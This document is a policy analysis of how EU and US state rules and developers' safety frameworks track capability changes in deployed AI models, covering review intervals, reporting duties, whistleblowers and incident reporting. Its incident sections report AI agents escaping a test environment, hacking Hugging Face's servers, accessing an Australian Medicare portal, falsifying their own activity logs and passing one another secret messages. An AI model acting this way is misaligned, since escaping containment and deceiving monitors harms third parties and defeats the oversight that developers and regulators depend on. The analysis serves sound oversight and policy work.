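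Anthropic has changed its approach twice. Under its May 2025 policy, a model needed a full assessment if its effective compute, a measure that combines raw computing with better training methods, was at least four times that of the last fully assessed model, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for how much they added. The policy that replaced it in February 2026 commits the company to a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In May 2026, Anthropic also revised its approach to updates between those reports. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on events rather than a fixed schedule.

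| Policy | Calendar | Events | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 proposal | Light review about every 3 months | Large updates | A series of small updates; abilities that only a full test would find |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Full assessment after 6 months' worth of improvements | Fourfold rise in effective compute | A sudden gain that the automated tests don't pick up |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | Updates on individual models between reports | Changes between reports that nobody flags |
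| OpenAI, 2025 | No fixed interval | New models, major changes in deployment, unexpectedly large gains from an update | Outside enhancements to an unchanged model |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | No fixed interval | More capable versions of a model | Outside enhancements to an unchanged model |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Screening at least every 6 months | Pre-training and deployment | Gains that appear soon after a screening |
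| Naver, 2024 | Review every 3 months | Sixfold rise in performance | Smaller gains between reviews |

The events that trigger a new assessment under OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies are mostly the developer's own actions. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, letting customers fine-tune a model or releasing its weights can require a new assessment, but a scaffold published by an outsider does not clearly require one, even though the framework describes one-time test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that in August 2026 the company announced it would rewrite the framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

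Google DeepMind reassesses a later version of a model if it is materially more capable and the company believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This does not cover an older version that someone else has enhanced. The company has some protection against this gap because it reviews information from monitoring after release and sets alert thresholds, which are meant to warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It may also test more often if progress outruns its safety buffer, but it has not committed to a schedule.

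Microsoft comes closer to covering outside improvements. It screens models every six months, and one stated purpose is to assess progress in fine-tuning and tools. But the screening looks for signs of frontier capability in general, so it might miss an enhancement that helps with only one dangerous task.

The same change can exceed one company's numerical trigger but not another's. An enhancement equivalent to multiplying training compute by five would exceed Anthropic's fourfold trigger of 2025 but not the sixfold trigger of Naver, a South Korean internet company, if both companies measured it in those terms. Naver suggests using the amount of compute as an indicator of capability, which would miss an enhancement that needs very little compute.

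The EU's code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, bases checks on both dates and events. According to METR, signatories run light tests at trigger points defined by, for example, time, user access or inference compute. They must also update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting its risks has been materially undermined. New information about a model already on the market can provide those grounds. Providers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but this schedule does not apply to older models they have surpassed. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. If someone else builds a scaffold for an unchanged model, the developer does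 not have to publish a new summary.

Event triggers also usually let the developer decide whether the event has happened. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself argued that its earlier policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would require costly safeguards or even a pause. A developer could have the same reason not to call an update "large". With a fixed schedule, such as every three months, it is much harder to dispute whether a check is due.

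### How old the information is when it arrives

Suppose reviews take place every T months and the results take another L months to reach the authority. If a new ability is equally likely to appear at any time between two reviews, it waits T/2 months on average for the next one. The average age of the information when it arrives is therefore

T/2 + L

The table assumes that results take one month to arrive. Its last column shows how much the frontier time horizon would grow between reviews if it doubled every four months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled human.

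| Interval between reviews | Average age of information | Longest delay | Growth of the frontier time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.5 months | 2 months | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 2.5 months | 4 months | 1.7-fold |
| 6 months | 4 months | 7 months | 2.8-fold |
| 12 months | 7 months | 13 months | 8-fold |

Moving from half-yearly to quarterly reviews shortens the average delay by a month and a half. Reporting results one month sooner saves as much time as shortening the interval between reviews by two months.

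The growth figures assume that the horizon doubles every four months, so it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) in t months. If the best model today can complete 10-hour tasks, the best model in six months would manage tasks of about 28 hours, and the best in a year about 80 hours. These results depend heavily on the doubling time. If the horizon doubled every seven months instead, it would grow 1.8-fold in six months and 3.3-fold in a year.

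These figures describe progress from one model to the next, not the growth of a single released model. A model released in January may not improve at all by the following January, or it may improve a lot because of one new scaffold. An authority can't predict which from the doubling time, but can use it to estimate how quickly a watch list could go out of date. If an authority revised its list only once a year, it could be missing a model with eight times the time horizon of any model on the list.

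### The cost of frequent reviews

The delay formula assumes that every review finds everything there is to find, which is less likely if testers rush. Anthropic originally committed to evaluating its models every three months. Anthropic says that finishing one round three days late gave its teams time to improve their elicitation. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Companies have an obvious interest in fewer deadlines, but Anthropic's reason is plausible.

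We can add this problem to the formula. If each review has a probability p of finding a new ability, independent of earlier reviews, it takes 1/p reviews on average to find it. The average age of the information becomes

T/2 + T(1/p − 1) + L

With a one-month lag, quarterly reviews that each have a 50% chance of finding a new ability report it an average of 5.5 months after it appears. Half-yearly reviews with a 90% chance report it after about 4.7 months. These probabilities are made up, but they show that less frequent, more careful reviews can produce fresher information. The advantage could be larger in practice, because a method that misses an ability once will probably miss it again.

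The computing may be affordable. A review with 100 tasks, five attempts at each and 10 million tokens per attempt would use up to 5 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that is $25,000, so reviewing ten models every quarter would cost $1 million a year. Expert time is likely to be harder to find. OpenAI first screens models with automated tests, then uses expert testers and outside evaluations that it describes as resource-intensive.

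More reviews also mean more false alarms. If each review has a 5% chance of showing a worrying rise that is only noise, 40 reviews a year will produce two false alarms on average, and someone has to investigate each. McKernon and colleagues also warn that demanding updates from developers too often could slow innovation or even deter companies from complying with a registry.

A sensible compromise is to run cheap automated tests on every listed model each quarter and save full assessments for models that are close to a capability threshold or affected by a trigger event. Triggers should include events outside the developer's control, such as a leak of a model's weights, a powerful new scaffold or a credible finding from an outside tester. The quarterly tests would give the authority a chance to catch unreported changes.

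## What developers must tell regulators

Regular testing can catch changes that nobody reported. But the developer will often know about them first, because it has the usage records, versions of the model without safeguards, and the staff who trained it. The EU and California require developers to share some of this information, and New York and Illinois will from 1 January 2027. The UK has no such law, so its AI Security Institute learns only what developers agree to share.

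Most of these duties start with an event, such as a release or an injury. In the earlier example, a developer released its model partly because the model could not complete one essential step of a cyberattack. A year later, the developer's own researchers might put the unchanged model in a new scaffold and find that it completes the step, even though nobody has used the model in an attack. In the EU, a developer that follows the code of practice would probably have to tell the AI Office, but in California it could usually keep the result to itself.

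### What the AI Act itself requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date, including test results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. They must also tell companies that build on a model about its capabilities and limitations. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, secure the models against attack, and report serious incidents. Both articles took effect on 2 August 2025. For models released before then, Article 111 gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply.

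These duties continue after release, but neither article requires a provider to send the AI Office every new test result. In the example, the result belongs in the developer's documentation, and the AI Office might not see it unless it asks.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request information from providers of general-purpose AI models. The request must state a purpose and a deadline, and a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. The EU has delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but Lawfare points out that the delay does not directly affect this power. If the Commission's AI Office requests only a named document, it will miss findings it has never heard of, so it would do better to ask what a provider has learned about a model since its last report.

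### Monitoring under the code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns these general duties into specific ones. Its safety and security chapter dates from July 2025 and applies to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that a provider complies with the AI Act. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

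The Code calls post-deployment monitoring "post-market monitoring". Signatories must gather information about what a model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. They use this information to check whether the risks are still acceptable and whether their Model Report needs an update. In the Model Report, a provider tells the AI Office how it tested a model and why it considers the risks acceptable.

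The Code lists 11 example monitoring methods, including collecting user feedback, paying people to report flaws, watching public forums and known malware for patterns of use, and analysing usage records while protecting privacy. Signatories must take the list into account but don't have to use every method. A provider that builds products on its own model must also monitor the model inside those products, which helps detect abilities that appear only when a model has tools.

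Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and they normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. These rules give the AI Office a source of findings that the developer does not fully control. A signatory doesn't have to provide this access for a model it has shown to be about as safe as, or safer than, an accepted reference model.

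The monitoring duty ends when the provider withdraws the model from the market. That makes sense for a model on the provider's own servers, but copies of an open-weight model will stay in use.

Between full assessments, signatories run what the Code calls "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests. The Code sets no interval for these and does not require them to meet its full quality standards. Each signatory chooses the trigger points for running them and must describe and justify its choice in its safety framework. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of that framework. If the lighter evaluations suggest a problem, the signatory must assess the model more broadly or deeply, up to a full reassessment.

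Leaving the choice to signatories lets them match the tests to the model, but it also lets a company choose triggers it will rarely reach. The AI Office receives every signatory's framework, so it can compare the frameworks and question the weakest.

### When a Model Report needs an update

The Code gives five examples of developments that can materially undermine a provider's case for accepting the risks and so require an update to its Model Report:

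- A condition has come true that the provider had named in advance as one that would invalidate its reasoning.
- The model's capabilities have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
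- Better test methods, or other developments, suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

The last example matters most for an unchanged model. Even if a developer argued that a new scaffold only revealed an ability the model had all along, there would be reason to update the report, because the original assessment would have been wrong. The cyberattack result would therefore probably qualify either way, since the developer had relied on the model's failure at that step. A modest rise on a general benchmark probably wouldn't qualify.

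The Code sets several time limits:

- After new information, the signatory should complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time".
- If it deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update and a full risk assessment before making the change available.
- For its most capable models on the market, it must provide an updated report "at least every six months".
- The AI Office must get access to an updated report "within five business days of a confirmed update".
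- The signatory must review its safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

For an unchanged model, the first limit is the weakest. The five days start when an update is confirmed, which requires the company's internal approvals, rather than when a researcher makes the discovery. If reassessing the model takes three months, the AI Office might hear about the cyberattack result more than three months after the discovery. A signatory acting in good faith can sometimes take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report without delay. A brief notice at the time of discovery would solve most of this problem, but the Code does not require one.

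The six-month rule has exceptions too. A signatory can skip an update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The first exception depends on how thoroughly the signatory tests the model, since one that repeats the same weak tests may honestly conclude that nothing has changed.

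A Model Report can give the AI Office much of the baseline record it needs. The report must include all test results relevant to systemic risk, an account of how the model's capabilities were elicited, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Each update comes with a log of what changed and why. The public sees much less, because signatories publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

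### Reports in California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their definitions. New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold as California, and all three states place the heavier duties on large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

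A new finding about an unchanged model does not trigger a transparency report. The developer also has a lot of influence over what counts as a substantial modification, because its published framework must explain how it identifies one. Two companies could make similar updates and reach different conclusions about whether to report them.

SB 53's stated purpose is broader than its reporting duties. The legislature's findings describe incident reports as a way to monitor and respond if advanced capabilities emerge, but a capability alone does not count as an incident under the law. An incident must involve actual harm, except in some cases where a model deceives its developer.

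SB 53 may also help indirectly, because it requires a large developer to comply with its own framework and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework commits the developer to reassess a model after a new finding, ignoring the finding could be a violation. But the developer might be able to reassess the model without telling the state.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that learned its model could complete the cyberattack step, but kept assuring customers that it could not, would risk breaking the law. Saying nothing would be safer for the company.

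A developer might also argue that the scaffold caused the harm. SB 53 excludes harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This defence would be weak if the scaffold only supplied tools and memory while the model planned the attack, but stronger if ordinary program code performed most of the steps in the attack.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same reporting duties. The governor signed its final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

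The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements to promote safety and transparency. Rulemaking by this office looks like the easiest way to close the gap in the United States. The office could propose a rule requiring developers to report any finding that materially weakens their published risk assessment, even if the model has not changed. A developer might challenge such a rule as going beyond the act, but the power to add reporting requirements is broad.

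Illinois goes further in checking what developers report by requiring independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to have a safety framework begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

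The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text the governor signed, describes how the audits would work. Each year, a large developer would hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company. The auditor would get unredacted documents and report on whether the developer had substantially complied with its duties. The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The engrossed text has the same trigger for transparency reports as California's law, so an unchanged model would not require a new transparency report.

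Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers operate both in these states and in the rest of the country. If so, the gap for unchanged models is also national.

The table compares the main duties. It leaves out incident reports, which have their own definitions and deadlines. The Illinois row follows the engrossed text.

| Rule | Who reports | What | When | To whom | Published? | Must they report a new finding about an unchanged model? |
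|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 91 | Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation and other information | On request | AI Office | No | Only if the request covers it |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Model Report and updates | At release, after material new information, and at least every six months for the most capable models | AI Office | Summary only, if necessary | Yes, if it materially undermines the case for accepting the risk |
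| California SB 53, since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers | Transparency report | When deploying a new or substantially modified model | The public | Yes, with redactions | No |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | No | Only if an assessment of internal use covers it |
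| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | The same two reports | As in California, but the state must agree to a different schedule | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | As in California, but the office may add reporting rules |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | The same two reports, and an audit from 2028 | As in California; audits are annual | The public; the state emergency agency; the attorney general | As in California; audit report redacted | As in California |

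### Models used only inside a company

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it. Such a model can still affect outsiders, as when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

EU reporting is tied to a model's release. A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market, which is also when post-market monitoring begins. Recital 97 of the AI Act indicates that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

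The AI Office has some information about a model before it receives the Model Report. The European Commission says that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The Code also requires signatories to assess risks during development. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model so far, including to develop or evaluate other models, but by the time it arrives, the company may have relied on the model for a long time.

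The state laws do more about internal use. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. New York also requires these summaries, but the state must agree to any other schedule. Both states keep the summaries confidential.

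As a result, California may receive regular information about a model that nobody outside the company can use, but none about a model with millions of users. But developers also use their released models themselves. If the company in the example assesses whether its own staff or automated agents could misuse the model's new hacking ability, its next summary to the state could include the result.

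SB 53 does not say how detailed a developer's summary of its assessments of risks from internal model use must be, and the summary has to cover only assessments the developer has carried out. The developer's framework must explain how it assesses these risks, which limits its freedom to skip the assessments, but the developer can write the framework in general terms.

### Developers know the most but choose what to measure

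There is a good argument for relying mainly on developers' reports. A developer can test a version of its model without safeguards, study how customers use it and read reasoning that is hidden from outsiders. It can also cheaply repeat a test with different settings. An authority that tried to rebuild all this knowledge from outside would spend a lot of money to learn less at a later date.

The developer decides which tests to run, how many tokens the model can use and when to stop testing, so an honest report can still miss an important ability. For example, a developer that tested with small token budgets could report its results accurately but understate what its models can do.

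Reporting duties that depend on what a company knows can also discourage it from looking for problems. The Code reduces this risk by requiring signatories to monitor their models as well as report what they find. The state laws impose no comparable general duty to keep testing released models, although a developer's own framework may commit it to that.

Verification is another weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group advocates stronger rules, but the text of SB 53 supports its point. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports but has no power under the law to inspect a developer's test results.

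Audits like those in Illinois would help with part of this. An auditor with unredacted documents could discover that a company ignored its own framework or left an unfavourable result out of its summary. But the audit covers compliance with the law, and the engrossed text does not require the auditor to retest the models. A company could pass the audit if its framework permits weak tests and it runs them as promised.

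A developer's report is good evidence of what the developer found, but much weaker evidence that it missed nothing. Regulators should therefore ask for the test conditions whenever a developer reports no change in what a model can do.

### The AI Office's first requests for information

In late August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models. The requests included questions about how providers monitor models already on the market.

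Before this, the AI Office had relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses a provider's practices and suggests improvements. The European Commission has said these remain its first choice for assessing compliance. A formal request adds legal pressure, since a misleading answer can lead to a fine. It also lets the AI Office put the same questions to many companies and compare the answers.

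Little is publicly known about the replies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* notes that the requests are not a public disclosure of enforcement findings, so receiving one does not suggest that a company broke the rules. Even complete answers about monitoring would mostly show whether a provider is likely to notice a new ability. The AI Office would have to ask about particular models to learn which abilities the provider has noticed.

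### Whistleblowers and complaints

A developer's own staff are the most direct source of information that the company would rather not share with an authority. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

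The second ground applies even when the company has no duty to report, so some employees can disclose capability information that their employer can legally withhold. Suppose a safety researcher finds that a released model can now give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and managers decide to do nothing. The company may not owe California a new transparency report, but the researcher could have a protected right to tell the attorney general.

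A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give each person who makes a report monthly updates and share reports with its directors at least quarterly. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. This demanding standard should deter some retaliation.

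These special protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). An engineer on a product team who happens to discover a dangerous ability may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but a worrying new ability may not be a violation.

Illinois will have whistleblower rules from January 2027. New York's law has none, because legislators removed them from an earlier version, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports.

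Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act, and the AI Office has had an online tool for such reports since November 2025. The Code also lists examples of good practice for a company with a healthy risk culture, which include telling staff about its whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. It does not strictly require either.

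Companies that build on a model are another independent source of information. They write scaffolds, connect the model to new tools and give it unfamiliar tasks, so they may discover an ability before the developer does. Article 89 of the AI Act gives them a right to complain to the AI Office about a provider. The complaint must set out the facts, the provisions at issue and why the company believes the provider infringed them.

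A complaint therefore has to allege an infringement, not just report a new ability. A customer could complain that the provider's documentation misstates what the model can do, or that the provider ignored evidence undermining its risk assessment. Some customers will hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on, and would find it easier to just send the AI Office their findings. The Code helps a little by requiring signatories to tell customers about direct channels for reporting serious incidents.

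California and New York let members of the public, including customers, report critical safety incidents. The state offices must review developers' reports, but they can choose whether to review the public's. These channels also cover only incidents, so a customer who finds a dangerous ability before anyone has misused it may have no official channel for reporting it.

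## Learning from incidents and records of use

Sometimes a model does something in the world that no test had shown it could do. Such an incident proves the ability just as a success in a test would, and it can also involve conditions that testers rarely recreate. For example, a break-in at a real company shows what a model can do against a real organisation with active defenders, which the studies of token budgets and scaffolds described earlier did not cover.

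Some incidents reveal more about how a test was set up than about what the model can do. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, a mistake at a testing partner had given Claude real internet access, and Anthropic described the techniques Claude used as fairly simple.

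The harm an incident causes is a poor guide to what it reveals about a model's capabilities. Suppose a model escapes from a test twice. The first time, an engineer notices and shuts it down within minutes. The second time, nobody is watching and it disables a hospital's computers. The model showed the same ability to escape both times, but a law that required reports only of harmful incidents would miss the first escape.

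*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition of an incident that includes near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. Lawmakers have some reason to prefer a narrower definition. It is usually easy to establish whether someone was hurt but harder to agree on whether someone could have been, and a small office can read only a limited number of reports.

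### Definitions and deadlines

The incident-reporting rules of the EU, California and New York cover models already on the market, but a new test result alone does not trigger them.

| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the duty took effect | 2 August 2025, under Article 55 of the AI Act | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | Theft of or tampering with model weights, or loss of control, if someone is injured or killed; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Largely as in California |
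| Deadline for the first report | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Near misses | No separate report, but one can require an updated Model Report | Only if the model deceived its developer | Largely as in California |

The Code's deadlines start when a provider learns that its model was involved in an incident, and California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers the incident. A developer with weak monitoring could therefore report months after the event and still be on time.

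Under the Code, a provider's incident report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, and the provider must send further reports until the matter is resolved. SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires much less: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. A developer that learns more may file an amended report but does not have to. A tester could use the EU report to try to reproduce what the model did, but the California report would probably leave out the scaffold, the token budget and even the model version.

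The legislature narrowed SB 53 by amendment, including by limiting some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. According to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, this weakened the duty to report hacking, while New York's bill at the time still required a report when there was only a potential for serious harm. New York's final amendments in March 2026 brought its definitions close to California's, so most of that difference appears to be gone.

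### The breach of Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face tested these rules. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be isolated when its agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI noticed irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

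California's 15-day deadline made no difference here, because the state did not consider the breach reportable. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold". The decision is easy to understand under most of the law's categories, since nobody died or was physically injured and there was no sign of a billion dollars in damage.

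It is less clear whether the incident fell under SB 53's category for deception, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. SB 53 exempts only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and this one tested hacking rather than deception, so a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had to report it. However, the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and SB 53 does not explain how to judge that.

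OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. It is disputed whether the company had to. Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues that the AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or tests before release. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, giving Hugging Face as an example. If that reading is correct, a provider may not know whether the Act covers a test until the test has gone wrong.

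The most useful information about capabilities came later, from outside investigators. OpenAI gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, access to its records, and the two groups published their findings in late August. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents had falsified logs and left one another secret messages. A short statement that a model had broken into a company would have left out these details. They showed that large groups of agents could coordinate over several days and hide some of what they were doing, which an ordinary test of one agent at a time could not have shown.

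The investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, so it could not show whether the agents already had these abilities in May. The investigators had also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. These limits were a condition of access, and no law gave the investigators a right to wider access.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that one of the two models in the test had not been released, which suggests that the other had. It matters for post-deployment monitoring how much of the attack the released model could have carried out alone. If it contributed a lot, its baseline was out of date while customers were already using it.

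California later learned more by investigating. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta also says OpenAI did not give details of dozens of the other incidents.

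The lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not on SB 53's reporting rules. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and that every major AI lab faces it. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta called the breach "entirely foreseeable", noting that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years. Even if he is right that such an attack was expected some day, the incident showed that these models, with this many agents, can attack real companies now. A regulator needs to know this to decide whether current safeguards are strong enough.

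### The Medicare portal

Information about an incident can take a long time to reach the government affected. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later. California's complaint also alleges that OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

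By the earlier estimate, information from quarterly tests would be about 76 days old on average when it arrived, though a routine test might never have revealed this behaviour. An incident report should be faster, since the event has already happened.

How much of the delay was avoidable depends on when OpenAI discovered the access. If it knew at once, it could have told the government in June. If it found out only while reviewing old records, stricter deadlines would have changed little, and better monitoring would have helped more. The EU and state rules also require companies to report to those jurisdictions' own authorities, so even a prompt report might not have reached Australia.

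### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, used the Hugging Face case to argue that current reporting rules do not reliably bring incidents to light or spread their lessons. Its brief makes seven recommendations:

- Require reports of near misses.
- Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
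- Make it easier to tell which agent, and whose, was responsible.
- Specify what data developers must preserve.
- Try out safe harbour arrangements that encourage early and candid reports.
- Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Several of these measures address problems that arose in the summer of 2026. Better attribution might have shortened the time between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. Rules on preserving data would help investigators look further back than 18 days, although saved logs are of limited use if agents can falsify them. A right to an independent investigation would stop the developer from deciding which questions are off limits.

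OpenAI now supports part of this agenda. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise confidential information. This would cover tests and near misses, but the proposal as quoted does not say that developers would have to report what they find.

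The main objection to reporting near misses is that a small office could receive more reports than it can assess. The lawsuit against OpenAI gives a rough idea of the numbers. If six large developers each reported 80 near misses a year, and each report took an official two working days to assess, the work would take 6 × 80 × 2 = 960 working days a year, or between four and five full-time staff. That seems affordable for a state or the AI Office.

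The workload depends almost entirely on the definition of a near miss. If every attempt by an agent to exceed its permissions counted, a developer running a million agent tasks a day, with one such attempt in every 10,000, would report 100 a day. Officials would learn to ignore these reports and could easily miss one that mattered.

A regulator could ask developers to promptly report any near miss in which a model reached a system outside the company, deceived its monitors, or did something that its last risk assessment assumed it could not do. Developers would send quarterly totals for everything else. A company that looks harder will find more, so treating a high quarterly count as a sign of bad safety would punish the companies with the best monitoring.

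Regulators also risk receiving too little information. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. If the office keeps interpreting the threshold as it did in August, that report may contain very little, even after a year with several well-publicised escapes.

A safe harbour would protect a company from some penalties if it reported an incident early and candidly. The argument for one became stronger in November, when Attorney General Bonta announced a lawsuit and cited the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI had reported to him. Whatever the merits of the case, some lawyers at other companies may now advise saying less or investigating less thoroughly.

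If reporting an incident removed all liability, a careless company could avoid penalties just by filing a report. It would also have an incentive to report every trivial event, adding to an already large volume of reports. Narrower protection would work better. The state could promise not to penalize a company solely on the basis of a prompt report, while keeping its power to act on evidence it found independently, on repeated failures and on false statements. Vague reports would not qualify for this protection.

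Who receives the reports may also matter. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses how systems run by regulators differ from those run by agencies without regulatory powers. A company has less to fear from an agency that cannot punish it, but that agency also cannot make it answer questions. California already separates receiving reports from enforcing the law, but SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general pass reports to other parts of government.

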